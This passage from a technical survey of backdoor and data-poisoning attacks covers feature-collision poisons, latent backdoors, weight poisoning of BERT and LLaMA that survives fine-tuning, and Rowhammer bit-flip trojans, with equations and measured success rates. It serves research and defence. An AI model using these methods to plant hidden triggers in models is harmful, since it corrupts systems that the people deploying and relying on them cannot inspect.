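If the victim retrains all the layers, the region between the poisons moves during training. Convex Polytope then succeeded less than 5% of the time unless the attacker surrounded the target in the feature spaces of several layers at once. A benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, which Aghakhani and colleagues report, also covers victims who train from random weights, which is harder for the attacker. On CIFAR-10, Bullseye Polytope's success rate was 85% against a frozen extractor that the attacker knew and 2.33% against networks trained from random weights. On TinyImageNet, a set of larger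 images, the rates were 100% and 44%. Fixed features therefore help the attacker greatly, but some poisons work without them.

### A trigger that never appears in the training data

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, used feature matching to plant a backdoor. The attacker pastes a small trigger patch onto an image from a source class and calls the result s̃. Then the attacker takes an ordinary image c from the class that triggered inputs should receive and looks for a poison z that solves

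minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖² over z, keeping every pixel of z within ε of c

The poisoned image looks like c and has c's correct label, but its features are those of an image with the trigger. Anyone inspecting the training data sees no wrong labels and no trigger patch.

One such poison would work only for one source image with the patch in one position. Saha and colleagues therefore optimised 100 poisons together. At each step, they drew new source images, pasted the patch at random positions and paired each poison with a patched image close to it in feature space. The poisons gradually spread over the region that patched images occupy.

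In the main experiment, the victim retrained only the final layer of AlexNet to separate two ImageNet classes, using 800 clean images per class and the 100 poisons. Over ten random pairs of classes, the poisoned model averaged 43.7% accuracy on source images with the trigger, compared with 98.7% for a clean model. The poisoned model's accuracy on clean images was 98.2%. With only two classes, every error on the triggered images counts as a success for the attacker, so the attack success rate was 56.3%. The BadNets method, which uses visible patches and wrong labels, reached 57.6%, so hiding the trigger reduced the success rate only slightly. With 20 classes, the attack succeeded on 69.3% of triggered images from one chosen source class, but on only 30.7% when the source could be any other class.

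Saha and colleagues also tested what happens when the victim trains more layers, keeping the network and data the same. They made the poisons match at the last convolutional layer, which stayed frozen throughout. The attack succeeded 49.6% of the time when the victim retrained only the final layer, and 35.4% of the time when the victim retrained all three fully connected layers from random weights. Results varied by 16 to 18 points around these averages, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

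In this experiment, the features that the attacker had matched stayed fixed in both cases, but the attack was weaker when three layers were trained instead of one. Several layers in sequence can learn to separate nearby points more easily than a single linear layer can. Feature matching therefore works best when the features stay fixed and the trained part is too simple to separate the poison from the image it imitates.

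### Lowering accuracy on every input

To ruin a classifier, an attacker must affect far more than one image or one trigger. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examines this goal when the victim trains a linear classification head on a frozen extractor.

Their main method begins by choosing bad weights ŵ for the classification head, which the attacker finds by editing the weights of a trained copy. It then looks for poisoned examples that satisfy

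∇ℓ(clean data; ŵ) + ∇ℓ(poisoned data; ŵ) = 0

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the classification head's weights. The poisoned examples then pull on ŵ exactly as hard as the clean ones, in the opposite direction, so training that reaches ŵ stays there.

A classification head is easy to corrupt with the right features, but natural-looking images rarely produce them. Lu and colleagues added 1,500 poisoned examples to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, on which the clean classifier was 89.71% accurate. When they inserted poisoned features directly, accuracy fell by 36.61 points. When they allowed images of any appearance, it fell by 29.54 points, but these images were meaningless noise with values about 100 times larger than normal. When they required the images to resemble real ones, accuracy fell by only 2.50 points. Finding the poisoned features first and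 then looking for images to match them increased the drop to 6.30 points.

Lu and colleagues conclude that transfer learning is more vulnerable than fine-tuning, but they use both terms for training a linear layer on a frozen extractor. Their comparison therefore does not show that training only the classification head is riskier than training every layer. In their "fine-tuning", the victim uses the same images that trained the extractor, and in their "transfer learning", the victim uses a new data set. The extractor is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in the first case and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in the second.

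The staged attack lowered accuracy by 21.53 points in the new-data case and 6.30 points in the same-data case. Most of this difference came from the roughly 12% of new-data poisons that had abnormally large pixel values. After the researchers removed those, the drop in the new-data case was 7.21 points.

They compared frozen extractors with full training only for a different attack, called unlearnable examples. In this attack, the attacker adds a little noise to every training image as an easy clue to the label, so that the network learns the noise instead of the content. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10, before and after the attack.

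| What the victim trains | Extractor trained on CIFAR-10 | Extractor trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| A linear layer on the frozen extractor | 89.71% → 82.16% | 93.03% → 85.15% |
| All layers, starting from the same extractor | 95.22% → 68.79% | 95.09% → 66.05% |
| All layers, starting from random weights | 94.77% → 19.93% | 94.42% → 18.89% |

Poisoning reduced accuracy much less when the CIFAR-10 extractor was frozen (7.55 points) than when all its layers were trained (26.43 points). This is probably because a frozen extractor cannot learn to detect the noise, so the classification head can use the noise only to the extent that existing features already respond to it.

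Freezing the feature extractor helps an attacker who wants one image mislabelled, because the feature space stays fixed during training and the attacker can map it in advance. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy everywhere is worse off, since most of the network's weights can no longer be changed and poisoned data can corrupt only the classification head.

### One poisoned example for a linear classifier

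The dog and fish experiment needed a single poison because it had a single target. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that one poisoned example can also be enough for a backdoor that works on every input. Their first theorem covers a linear classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and no constant term. Training minimises

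½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y w · x)

over the training examples x with labels y. The constant C sets how strongly errors count against large weights.

The attacker picks a random direction u and adds one example x_p = r u with the label +1. The attacker does not need to see the other examples, but must know the training method, C, the number n of clean examples, a limit R on their length and a limit B on the size of the classifier's outputs. The proof also requires u to be nearly perpendicular to every clean example, with the cosine of the angle between them below a small number τ. In high dimensions, a random direction probably meets this condition. With 1,000 examples of 2,048 numbers each, the condition holds for τ = 0.1 more than 99% of the time.

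Suppose that training ended with w · x_p below 1. The poison would then still add its full pull, C x_p, to the weights. It would contribute C r² to the score w · x_p, while the clean examples could take away at most C n τ R r. The score would therefore reach 1 after all, a contradiction, whenever

r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

If the poison x_p is longer than this, w · x_p is at least 1. At test time, the attacker adds B x_p to an input, which raises its score by at least B. No clean input scores below −B, so the new score is never negative and the classifier outputs +1.

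The poison may have to be much longer than the clean examples. With n = 1,000, τ = 0.1, R = 1 and C = 1, the formula requires r to be just over 100, which is about 100 times the maximum length of a clean example. If the attacker knows a direction that the clean data does not use, τ is zero and a length just above 1 is enough. Peinemann and colleagues also prove that in that case the poison does not affect the classifier's answers to clean inputs.

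Their experiments needed much less than the formula requires. In all the classification tasks, including spam detection and CIFAR-10 sorted into vehicles and animals, a single poisoned example made the model give every triggered test input the attacker's label. The poisoned examples for these two tasks were no longer than the longest clean example, although the CIFAR-10 trigger was about four times that length. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a filter would detect such examples.

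To apply the theorem to a classification head on a frozen extractor, where the vectors x are features, the attacker has to find a real image whose features equal r u and a change to the test input that shifts its features by B x_p. The theorem does not guarantee that either exists. Lu and colleagues had trouble turning poisoned features back into natural-looking images, which suggests that finding them would often be the hardest part. The attacker here also chooses the poison's label and alters the test input, while Shafahi and colleagues allowed their attacker to do neither.

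### How much the attacker must know about the extractor

One objection to feature matching is that attackers rarely know which extractor the victim uses. Shafahi and colleagues respond that standard public networks are widely used. The Bullseye Polytope experiments on CIFAR-10 show how much knowing the extractor helps the attacker.

| What the attacker has | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The victim's own extractor | 85% |
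| One other extractor, of the same or a different architecture | 10% or less |
| 18 substitutes trained on the same images as the victim's extractor | 42.5% |
| 18 substitutes that share no training images with the victim's extractor | 20–25% |

The first two rates come from Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, which allowed smaller pixel changes and used 25 poisons, so they are not directly comparable with the other two. In that benchmark, a network with the victim's architecture but different weights was almost useless to the attacker. An attacker can recover part of the lost success by training many substitute networks, but mostly when they also have the extractor's training data. The objection is therefore sound when a company trains its own extractor on private images, but weak when it downloads a standard model.

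The attack can also fail when the attacker knows the extractor. In the same benchmark, the original feature collision attack succeeded 22% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 49% on TinyImageNet with the victim's exact extractor, compared with 100% in 2018. Tighter limits on pixel changes do not explain the difference. The benchmark allowed each pixel to change by up to 8 levels out of 255, while Shafahi and colleagues also reached 100% with a limit of 2. Image size may be part of the reason, because the large photographs of dogs and fish used in 2018 gave the attacker many more pixels to adjust.

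Owners could also make feature matching harder through adversarial training, which teaches the extractor to resist the slight pixel changes that the attack uses to move an image a long way in feature space. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, note earlier evidence that ordinary adversarial training gives some protection against poisoning but reduces accuracy. They adapted it to poisoning directly. Their method splits each training batch into two random groups and treats one as targets. It runs a few steps of a poisoning attack on the other group to push the targets towards a wrong label, then trains the network on both groups with their correct labels.

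Geiping and colleagues report that this defence withstood attacks designed to evade it and reduced accuracy less than ordinary adversarial training did. It works by updating weights, but an owner who keeps a downloaded extractor frozen can update only the classification head, which doesn't change how far a small alteration moves the features. Protection against that movement has to come from whoever trained the extractor, who could also have planted a backdoor in it.

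## Attacks that survive replacement of the classification head

People who download a trained model for a new task usually replace its classification head, which removes any backdoor in the head. A backdoor survives only if it is in the feature extractor and the new head, trained on clean data, still maps the features it produces to a wrong label. Unlike a data poisoner, the supplier of a model controls the extractor but none of the victim's training examples.

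### From American to Swedish traffic signs

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tested whether an ordinary backdoor would carry over from one model to another. They trained a network to recognise three classes of US traffic signs and poisoned its data so that a trigger the size of a Post-it note led to a random wrong label. The network mislabelled more than 98% of signs carrying a yellow square trigger. Then, as a victim might, they kept the convolutional layers, increased the number of classes to five and retrained all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. For comparison, they did the same with a US network trained on clean data.

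| Origin of the Swedish network | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, trigger neurons amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, trigger neurons amplified 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The backdoor survived in a weaker form. The trigger lowered the Swedish network's accuracy by 13.3 points, compared with 2.5 points when the US network had no backdoor. Gu and colleagues traced the effect to three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present. The victim had kept that layer, so the same neurons responded to the trigger on Swedish signs. Multiplying these neurons' input weights by 20 before releasing the model made the trigger much more harmful. It also left clean accuracy 4.4 points below that of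 the network without the backdoor, although the paper's text gives the loss as 3%.

The experiment measured lost accuracy, not how often the network gave a label chosen by the attacker. The attacker could hardly have controlled the label, because the weight on a feature changes in proportion to that feature in each training step. If a feature is zero on every clean image, its new weights stay close to their random starting values, so the trigger pushes the scores in an arbitrary direction. To control the label, the attacker needs the trigger to produce features that the new classification head will learn to recognise from the victim's data.

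### Tying the trigger to features instead of a label

*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the latent backdoor, which is designed to survive replacement of the classification head. For example, an attacker might want a company's future face recognition system to mistake anyone wearing the trigger for one particular employee. The company will build the system from a public model that recognises celebrities but has no class for the employee. The attacker collects a few photographs of the employee and many of other people, gives the public model a temporary classification layer that includes the employee, and retrains the model.

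The attacker then picks an inner layer K and searches for a trigger pattern Δ that makes other people's photographs resemble the employee's at that layer:

Δ = argmin over Δ of Σ ‖F_K(A(x, Δ)) − F_K(x_t)‖²

Here F_K(x) is the output of layer K for image x, A(x, Δ) is the image with the trigger pasted on, and the sum runs over the collected images x and the employee's photographs x_t. This step changes only the trigger. In the next step, the attacker fixes the trigger and adjusts the model's weights to minimise

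ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ ‖F_K(A(x, Δ)) − φ‖²

where φ is the average output of layer K for the employee's photographs. The first term is the ordinary training loss, which preserves clean accuracy. The second moves images with the trigger towards φ, and λ sets its weight. Finally, the attacker puts the original classification layer back, so the released model has no output for the employee and a test of its labels reveals nothing.

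The victim unknowingly completes the attack by training the new layers on clean photographs of the employee, which teaches them to assign the employee's name to layer-K outputs near φ. An image with the trigger also produces an output near φ at layer K, so the later layers give it the same name, however the victim trained them. This argument holds only if the victim freezes every layer up to K and includes the employee among the new classes. The attacker can encourage freezing by recommending it in the model's instructions, as honest suppliers also do.

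Yao and colleagues produced feature collisions by altering the extractor until it gave every image with the trigger the target's features. Shafahi and colleagues instead kept the extractor fixed and altered one image until it had the target's features.

The attack was tested on four tasks, with a square trigger covering 4% of the image. The attacker had between 3 and 50 images of the target class, and the last column shows the results with only one image.

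| New task | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, backdoored origin | Clean accuracy, clean origin | Attack success rate with one target image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 46.6% |
| US traffic signs | 100% | 85.6% | 84.7% | 70.1% |
| Faces | 100% | 91.8% | 97.4% | 92.4% |
| Irises | 100% | 90.8% | 90.4% | 78.6% |

Yao and colleagues describe the clean accuracies as comparable. That is true of three tasks, but the face recognition model lost 5.6 points, and a victim who also tried a clean model would probably notice the drop.

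Optimising the trigger was essential. With 100 random patterns on traffic signs instead, the attack succeeded less than 20% of the time. The source of the target images mattered less. Smartphone pictures of stop signs were enough for a 100% success rate against a model that the victim trained on a standard collection of US signs. In another test, the attacker used low-resolution headshots of politicians from a web search, and the victim trained on frames from online videos. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time with one politician as the target and about 60% with nine different targets in the same model.

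The attack's success depends heavily on which layers the victim freezes. Yao and colleagues placed a backdoor at layer 14 of a 16-layer face recognition network and varied the number of frozen layers. The success rate fell to 0% when fine-tuning included any layer before the 14th. An attacker would therefore prefer an early layer, but the method worked well only from the last convolutional layer or the first fully connected layer onwards. Earlier layers had too many outputs to match with the data and computing power available, though an attacker with more of both might succeed. The victim doesn't know where the backdoor is, so retraining every layer is safest, but with a small data set, retraining more layers lowered the new model's clean accuracy.

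In *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020) start from the same argument about frozen layers but give the attacker less data. Without the original training set, the attacker makes substitutes by adjusting an average public example until the model assigns it to a class with high confidence. The attacker selects a few inner neurons, searches for a trigger that activates them strongly, and retrains some of the weights between those neurons and the output.

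On face images, brain scans and heart recordings, this attack succeeded 91.3% to 96.8% of the time on data from the original collections and 98.4% to 100% on outside data. Clean accuracy was at most 3.1% lower than the original model's. But these figures were measured on the altered model before any defence, and some of the retrained weights are in layers that a victim would normally replace. Yao and colleagues' results are therefore much better evidence that a backdoor can survive a new classification head.

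### Language models retrained in every layer

Users of language models often fine-tune all the weights, leaving none of the frozen layers that a latent backdoor needs. Kurita, Michel and Neubig studied this case with BERT in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020). Weight poisoning is mainly a training-time attack, in which the attacker trains a public model on poisoned text and then distributes the resulting weights. The triggers are rare strings such as "cf", and the attacker might want any film review containing one to be classified as positive.

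The attacker needs weights θ that still contain the backdoor after the victim's training. If L_P is the loss on text with the trigger, which is small when the backdoor works, and L_FT is the victim's loss on clean text, one step of fine-tuning changes L_P by approximately

−η ∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ)

where η is the learning rate, or step size. When the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative and the victim's training weakens the backdoor. For example, with gradients (1, 2) and (3, −2), the product is −1, and a step with η = 0.1 raises the backdoor's loss by about 0.1. The method RIPPLe (Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning) discourages this by training the poisoned model to minimise

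L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ))

The penalty is zero when fine-tuning would not weaken the backdoor. An attacker who doesn't have the victim's data estimates L_FT from a similar public data set. The formula accounts for only one step of fine-tuning, while real fine-tuning takes many.

Kurita and colleagues added a second technique, embedding surgery, which edits weights directly. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment. Before running RIPPLe, the attacker replaces the trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words that suggest the target class, such as "great" for positive reviews. The triggers are rare strings that hardly ever occur in the victim's data, so fine-tuning barely changes their embeddings, just as clean Swedish signs barely changed the weights on the inactive neurons.

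The table shows attack success rates ("label flip rates" in the paper) on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. "Plain" means poisoned training without either technique. The victim fine-tuned every weight, first with the usual settings and then with a higher learning rate and smaller batches.

| Data the attacker used | Usual settings: plain / RIPPLe / RIPPLe with surgery | Higher rate, smaller batches: plain / RIPPLe / RIPPLe with surgery |
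|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% / 100% / 100% | 39.5% / 50.5% / 63.1% |
| IMDb film reviews | 14.5% / 99.8% / 100% | 10.3% / 29.6% / 52.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 100% / 100% / 100% | 25.5% / 14.3% / 50.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 100% / 100% / 100% | 14.7% / 10.3% / 55.8% |

With the usual settings, even plain poisoning nearly always survived. The more aggressive settings weakened every attack but also lowered a clean model's accuracy from 92.9% to 90.9%. Under these settings, RIPPLe alone did worse than plain poisoning in two of the four cases. Surgery without any poisoned training reached only 30.1% to 38.6%. Plain poisoning with surgery reached 29.0% to 57.2%. It did worse than RIPPLe with surgery in three of the four cases and slightly better with Amazon reviews (57.2% compared with 55.8%).

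The trigger can also be a meaningful word. Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies, with the usual fine-tuning settings, and obtained a 100% success rate and 92% clean accuracy. Spam detection was much harder to attack. Even with the victim's own data, RIPPLe succeeded 0.4% of the time alone and 57.8% with surgery. Plain poisoning reached 97.1%, but it lowered the model's score on clean email from 99.0 to 41.0 on a 100-point scale, so the victim would have noticed. Kurita and colleagues suggest that spam contains such obvious signs, such as repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes, that a trigger cannot easily outweigh them.

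### Planting the backdoor in the lower layers

In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) attribute the removal of these backdoors at higher learning rates to their location in the upper layers. Earlier attacks calculate the loss from the top layer's output, so their training changes the upper layers most. Fine-tuning on a new task also changes those layers most, and so overwrites the backdoor.

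Their remedy is to calculate a loss at every layer. Like the Vision Transformer, BERT has a classification token, and normally only its final state reaches the classification head. Layerwise Weight Poisoning sends the state after every layer through one shared linear classification head C and minimises

Σᵢ [ ℓ(C(ĥᵢ), t) + ℓ(C(hᵢ), y) ]

where hᵢ is the state after layer i for clean text with the correct label y, and ĥᵢ is the state for text with the trigger, which should receive the attacker's label t. The paper's printed formula swaps the clean and triggered states, which would teach the model to misclassify clean text, but the accompanying description makes the intended version clear. Under this loss, even the first layers must produce a state that C can read as the attacker's label when the trigger is present. They can't leave that work to the upper layers.

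Li and colleagues also tried triggers made of two rare strings. An additional loss term trains the model to label text correctly when it contains only one of the strings, so the backdoor responds only to the combination. An owner who searches the vocabulary for suspicious single words would find nothing, and searching for pairs would mean testing as many pairs as the square of the number of words.

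They poisoned BERT at a learning rate of 0.00002, then fine-tuned it on clean data at 0.0001 for film reviews and 0.00005 for spam. The table gives attack success rates. Its last column gives the share of triggered texts that an unpoisoned model assigns to the target class.

| Data for poisoning → data for fine-tuning | Plain | RIPPLe | Layerwise | Layerwise, two-part trigger | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
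| SST-2 → SST-2 | 12.0% | 18.0% | 56.5% | 54.5% | 8.9% |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 14.4% | 16.0% | 51.0% | 42.0% | 8.9% |
| SST-2 → IMDB | 11.0% | 11.5% | 15.0% | 13.8% | 8.6% |
| IMDB → IMDB | 17.7% | 24.5% | 44.0% | 39.0% | 8.6% |
| Lingspam → Lingspam | 82.1% | 85.2% | 81.2% | 91.2% | 0.7% |
| Enron → Lingspam | 44.2% | 36.2% | 79.2% | 92.0% | 0.7% |
| Lingspam → Enron | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 32.2% | 0.4% |
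| Enron → Enron | 33.6% | 20.4% | 48.4% | 72.4% | 0.4% |

On SST-2, the older attacks had almost disappeared, while the layerwise attack still changed more than half of the labels. The layerwise-attacked model's clean accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 92.5% for a clean model. The attack was weak on IMDB after poisoning with SST-2, with a label-change rate only 6.4 points above the clean model's. It also brought no gain on Lingspam when the poisoning data came from Lingspam, although it helped considerably when the data came from Enron. In the spam experiments, two-part triggers did better than single ones. Li and colleagues think learning the connection between the two parts made the backdoor harder to erase, but they did not test this explanation.

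Text length may explain the weak result on IMDB. Its reviews average 230 words, compared with 10 in SST-2, and the main experiment inserted only one trigger per text. With five triggers per review, the layerwise attack's success rate on IMDB rose from 15.0% to 40.4%, and with ten it reached 55.7%. The attack therefore needs either short texts or many copies of the trigger, which a reader could notice.

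The layerwise attack's advantage over earlier methods is smaller than the SST-2 figures suggest. Li and colleagues left embedding surgery out of their version of RIPPLe, although Kurita and colleagues had found that it helped most at higher learning rates. The learning rate of 0.0001 is also at least twice the usual rate for BERT. At 0.00002, all the attacks worked, and the older ones fell below 50% only at about 0.00007. The layerwise attack's advantage is mainly against victims who fine-tune at unusually high learning rates.

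To find out where the backdoor had survived, the researchers fine-tuned the poisoned model on SST-2 and read a label from the classification token after each layer. The lower layers still gave the attacker's label when the trigger was present and the correct label otherwise, but the effect faded in the top few layers. The researchers also compared the token's states with and without the trigger, which already differed in the first layers of the layerwise model but were nearly identical in those of the RIPPLe model. These tests support the view that the backdoor survived in the lower layers, but they measure outputs and don't show how far fine-tuning had moved each layer's weights.

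This seems to contradict the face recognition experiment, in which fine-tuning any layer below the backdoor destroyed it. The results may differ because the victim's training changed the lower layers by different amounts. A latent backdoor depends on a close match at one layer, and even a modest change to the layers below can spoil that match. Layerwise poisoning trains every layer to respond to the trigger, so the lower layers can keep their response even if the upper layers lose part of theirs. The two experiments also used different kinds of networks and data, so neither gives a general rule about which layers an owner has to retrain.

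### Fine-tuning only a few weights

Retraining every weight of a large language model is expensive, so many users train only a small number of weights. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. Prompt-tuning and P-tuning v1 also keep the original weights fixed, but train a short sequence of artificial embeddings that is fed to the model along with the text. These methods save memory but preserve any backdoor in the original weights. Clean training data rarely contains the trigger, so training has little effect on how the model responds to it.

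In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) measured the difference on BERT, its variant RoBERTa, and LLaMA, a larger language model Meta released in 2023. Their triggers were a rare word, a fixed sentence and a particular sentence structure. In every case below, the victim fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean SST-2 data.

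| Data for poisoning | Model and trigger | All weights | LoRA | Prompt-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BERT, rare word | 77.63% | 99.70% | 98.78% |
| IMDB | RoBERTa, rare word | 13.75% | 99.74% | 100% |
| IMDB | LLaMA, rare word | 33.66% | 100% | 100% |
| IMDB | LLaMA, fixed sentence | 14.19% | 100% | 100% |
| IMDB | LLaMA, sentence structure | 47.19% | 70.85% | 95.05% |
| SST-2 | LLaMA, fixed sentence | 99.67% | 100% | 100% |

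Full fine-tuning did not reliably remove the backdoor. When the attacker had poisoned LLaMA with SST-2, the data set on which the victim later trained, the fixed-sentence backdoor survived almost intact. Still, training fewer weights made the attack stronger in nearly every comparison. P-tuning v2, which trains more weights than P-tuning v1, removed more of the backdoor. On RoBERTa, the attack's average success rate was 58.83% with v2 and 90.43% with v1.

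The results for the sentence-structure trigger are harder to interpret. Clean reviews can contain the same structure, which may explain why LoRA fine-tuning weakened this backdoor more than the others. The comparison also lacks a success rate for unpoisoned models, so some of the apparent successes may be ordinary errors on oddly phrased text. Zhao and colleagues leave tests on much larger models, such as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, to future work.

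The owner can also use the persistence of these backdoors to detect triggered inputs. Zhao and colleagues train a second copy of the poisoned model on text with random labels, again changing only a few weights. The copy's confidence falls on ordinary text but stays high for the attacker's label when the trigger is present, so the owner can reject inputs that produce unusually high confidence. For LLaMA with LoRA and IMDB poisoning, this reduced the success rate of the rare-word and fixed-sentence attacks from 100% to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points. The sentence-structure attack still succeeded 29.04% of the time.

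## Direct changes to final-layer weights

A data poisoner can corrupt a classification head only through training, so the results depend both on how well the attacker steered what the head learned and on what control of that layer can achieve. An attacker who directly edits only the final layer's weights doesn't rely on training, so the results show the effect of controlling that layer.

Most of this research relies on memory faults. The best known is Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips in which heavy access to some rows of cells can change bits (stored 0s and 1s) in neighbouring rows. An attacker whose program runs on the same machine as the model could use Rowhammer to alter weights even without permission to write to them. Faults during training affect what the model learns, while faults after deployment affect only the copy in memory.

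### Faults while the victim trains

In *FooBaR*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021) simulated an attacker who disturbs a network's calculations while it trains on clean data. The attack targeted ReLU, a function that many networks apply to each unit's output to replace negative numbers with zero. When the network trained on images of the attacker's chosen class, such as the digit 8, the simulated fault set the outputs of selected units in a hidden layer to zero. The later layers then learned to associate zeros in those positions with "8".

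After training, the attacker needs no more faults, only an input x that produces the same zeros. For units in the first hidden layer, this means solving

wⱼ · x + bⱼ ≤ 0

for every faulted unit j, where wⱼ and bⱼ are the unit's weights and constant. The attacker must therefore recover those weights from the trained model. Across the experiments on handwritten digits, between 60% and 100% of the crafted inputs received the target label when the attacker had faulted as few as 25 units. In the simplest network, clean accuracy stayed between 96.9% and 98%, compared with about 97.3% without the attack. But each of those networks faced only 12 crafted inputs, and most of them looked like noisy icons instead of digits. FooBaR does not provide a small trigger that works on any ordinary image.

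Cai, Zhang and Yao (2022) proposed using Rowhammer during training to change feature maps, the grids of numbers that a network's layers produce. *DeepVenom* (Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2024) then attacked weights on real machines. The victim downloads a clean public model, attaches a new final layer and fine-tunes every weight on clean data. The attacker knows the public model but not the new layer, so they choose the bit flips and trigger without using it. As in the latent backdoor, the flips make triggered images produce inner features like those of the target class.

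In DeepVenom, the attacker repeats the flips at several points because further fine-tuning would gradually erase the backdoor. A total of 11 to 49 flips gave an average attack success rate of 97.8% and lowered clean accuracy by an average of 0.1%. The victim then saves the backdoor along with the model. The attack succeeds without planned changes to the final layer, so its results are evidence about the feature extractor.

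### Editing a finished model before delivery

A contractor who trains a model can edit its weights directly afterwards, without having to cause a memory fault. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, built a backdoor this way by creating a path from the trigger to the target class's logit. In the convolutional layers, the attacker replaces a few filters with ones that contain the trigger pattern and so respond strongly to it. In deeper networks, the attacker instead optimises the trigger so that clean and triggered images produce different values at a chosen layer.

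The attacker then picks units in the hidden fully connected layers that can be removed with little effect on accuracy. The attacker increases the weights into those units until the distributions of their outputs on clean and triggered images overlap by less than 1%, and then edits the final layer by raising the weights from those units to the target class. This last edit has little effect on how the model classifies clean images because the units now respond mainly to the trigger.

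Hong and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and faces. The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by at most three percentage points. It needed 50 to 250 sample images and no training data. On CIFAR-10, 50 images were enough for a 100% success rate, while a poisoning attack needed at least 1,000 poisoned training images for a similar result.

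The attacker can also protect the edits against fine-tuning by adjusting the units' constants so that their outputs are close to zero on clean images. Further training then barely changes the edited weights, as with the rare trigger words in language models. After five rounds of fine-tuning, the success rate of the handcrafted backdoors fell by at most about 11%, compared with 16% for poisoned models. This advantage is modest, and the method edits the whole network, so measuring the final layer's contribution requires an attack that changes only that layer.

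### Targeted Bit Trojan

*TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) describes the Targeted Bit Trojan, which changes a few final-layer weights in a deployed model. The attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and has a small batch of test images, but has no access to the training data.

The attack starts with the weights that connect the features to the target class. For each one, the attacker calculates how strongly a small change would affect the loss, and keeps the features whose weights have the largest effect. The attacker next optimises a small patch x̂ to drive those features up, solving

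minimise ‖g(x̂) − (10, …, 10)‖² over x̂

where g(x̂) lists the selected features when the extractor receives the patch. Nothing in the extractor changes. Finally, gradient descent adjusts only the selected weights, so that clean images keep their correct labels and images with the patch receive the target label. The difference between the old and new weights, written in binary, gives the bits to flip.

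Rakin and colleagues emphasise that flipping 84 of 88 million bits gave the attack a 92% success rate on CIFAR-10. The same flips lowered the ResNet-18 network's accuracy from 91.9% to about 82%, a loss its owner would probably notice. Changing more weights reduced the drop in accuracy.

| Weights changed | Bits flipped | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 79.70% | 79.54% |
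| 24 | 84 | 91.93% | 82.28% |
| 97 | 413 | 93.23% | 89.09% |
| 188 | 803 | 95.62% | 89.23% |

The attack did much worse on house numbers. With 150 changed weights in a VGG-16 network, it succeeded 73.81% of the time and lowered clean accuracy from 99.56% to 73.87%. This is probably partly because the scores of clean images also depend on the features that matter most to the target class, so changing those features' weights alters clean scores too. On the same task, BadNets, which poisoned the training data and so could change every layer, succeeded 99.98% of the time and kept 98.95% clean accuracy.

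The extractor also limits which triggers will work. For one CIFAR-10 target class, the attack had a success rate of 80.82% with the patch in the bottom right corner and 96.41% with it in the top left. An attacker who cannot retrain the extractor has to find a pattern and position that it already responds to.

Rakin and colleagues adapted the attack to Network in Network, a design without a fully connected output layer. The attack succeeded 99% of the time, though accuracy on clean inputs fell to 77%. A network without a separate classification head still has weights that produce its class scores, and an attacker who can write to memory can change them.

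### Why one final-layer weight can be enough

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reduced the change to one bit of one weight. Their attack, OneFlip, first finds a final-layer weight that it can increase without harming clean accuracy, then designs a trigger for the feature attached to that weight. Earlier attacks chose the trigger first, then searched for weights that would make it effective.

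Suppose the feature has the value a, and the weight connecting it to the target class t rises from w to w′. This adds (w′ − w)a to the logit of t and leaves every other logit unchanged. In the paper's illustration, the weight rises from 0.75 to 1.5. If the feature is 0.1 on a clean image, this change adds 0.075 to the logit. If the trigger raises the feature to 10, the change adds 7.5, which raises the feature's contribution from 7.5 to 15.

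The trigger also affects the other classes, because each has its own weight on the same feature. If the trigger changes only this feature, class t beats a rival class k when

(w′ − wₖ)a > mₖ

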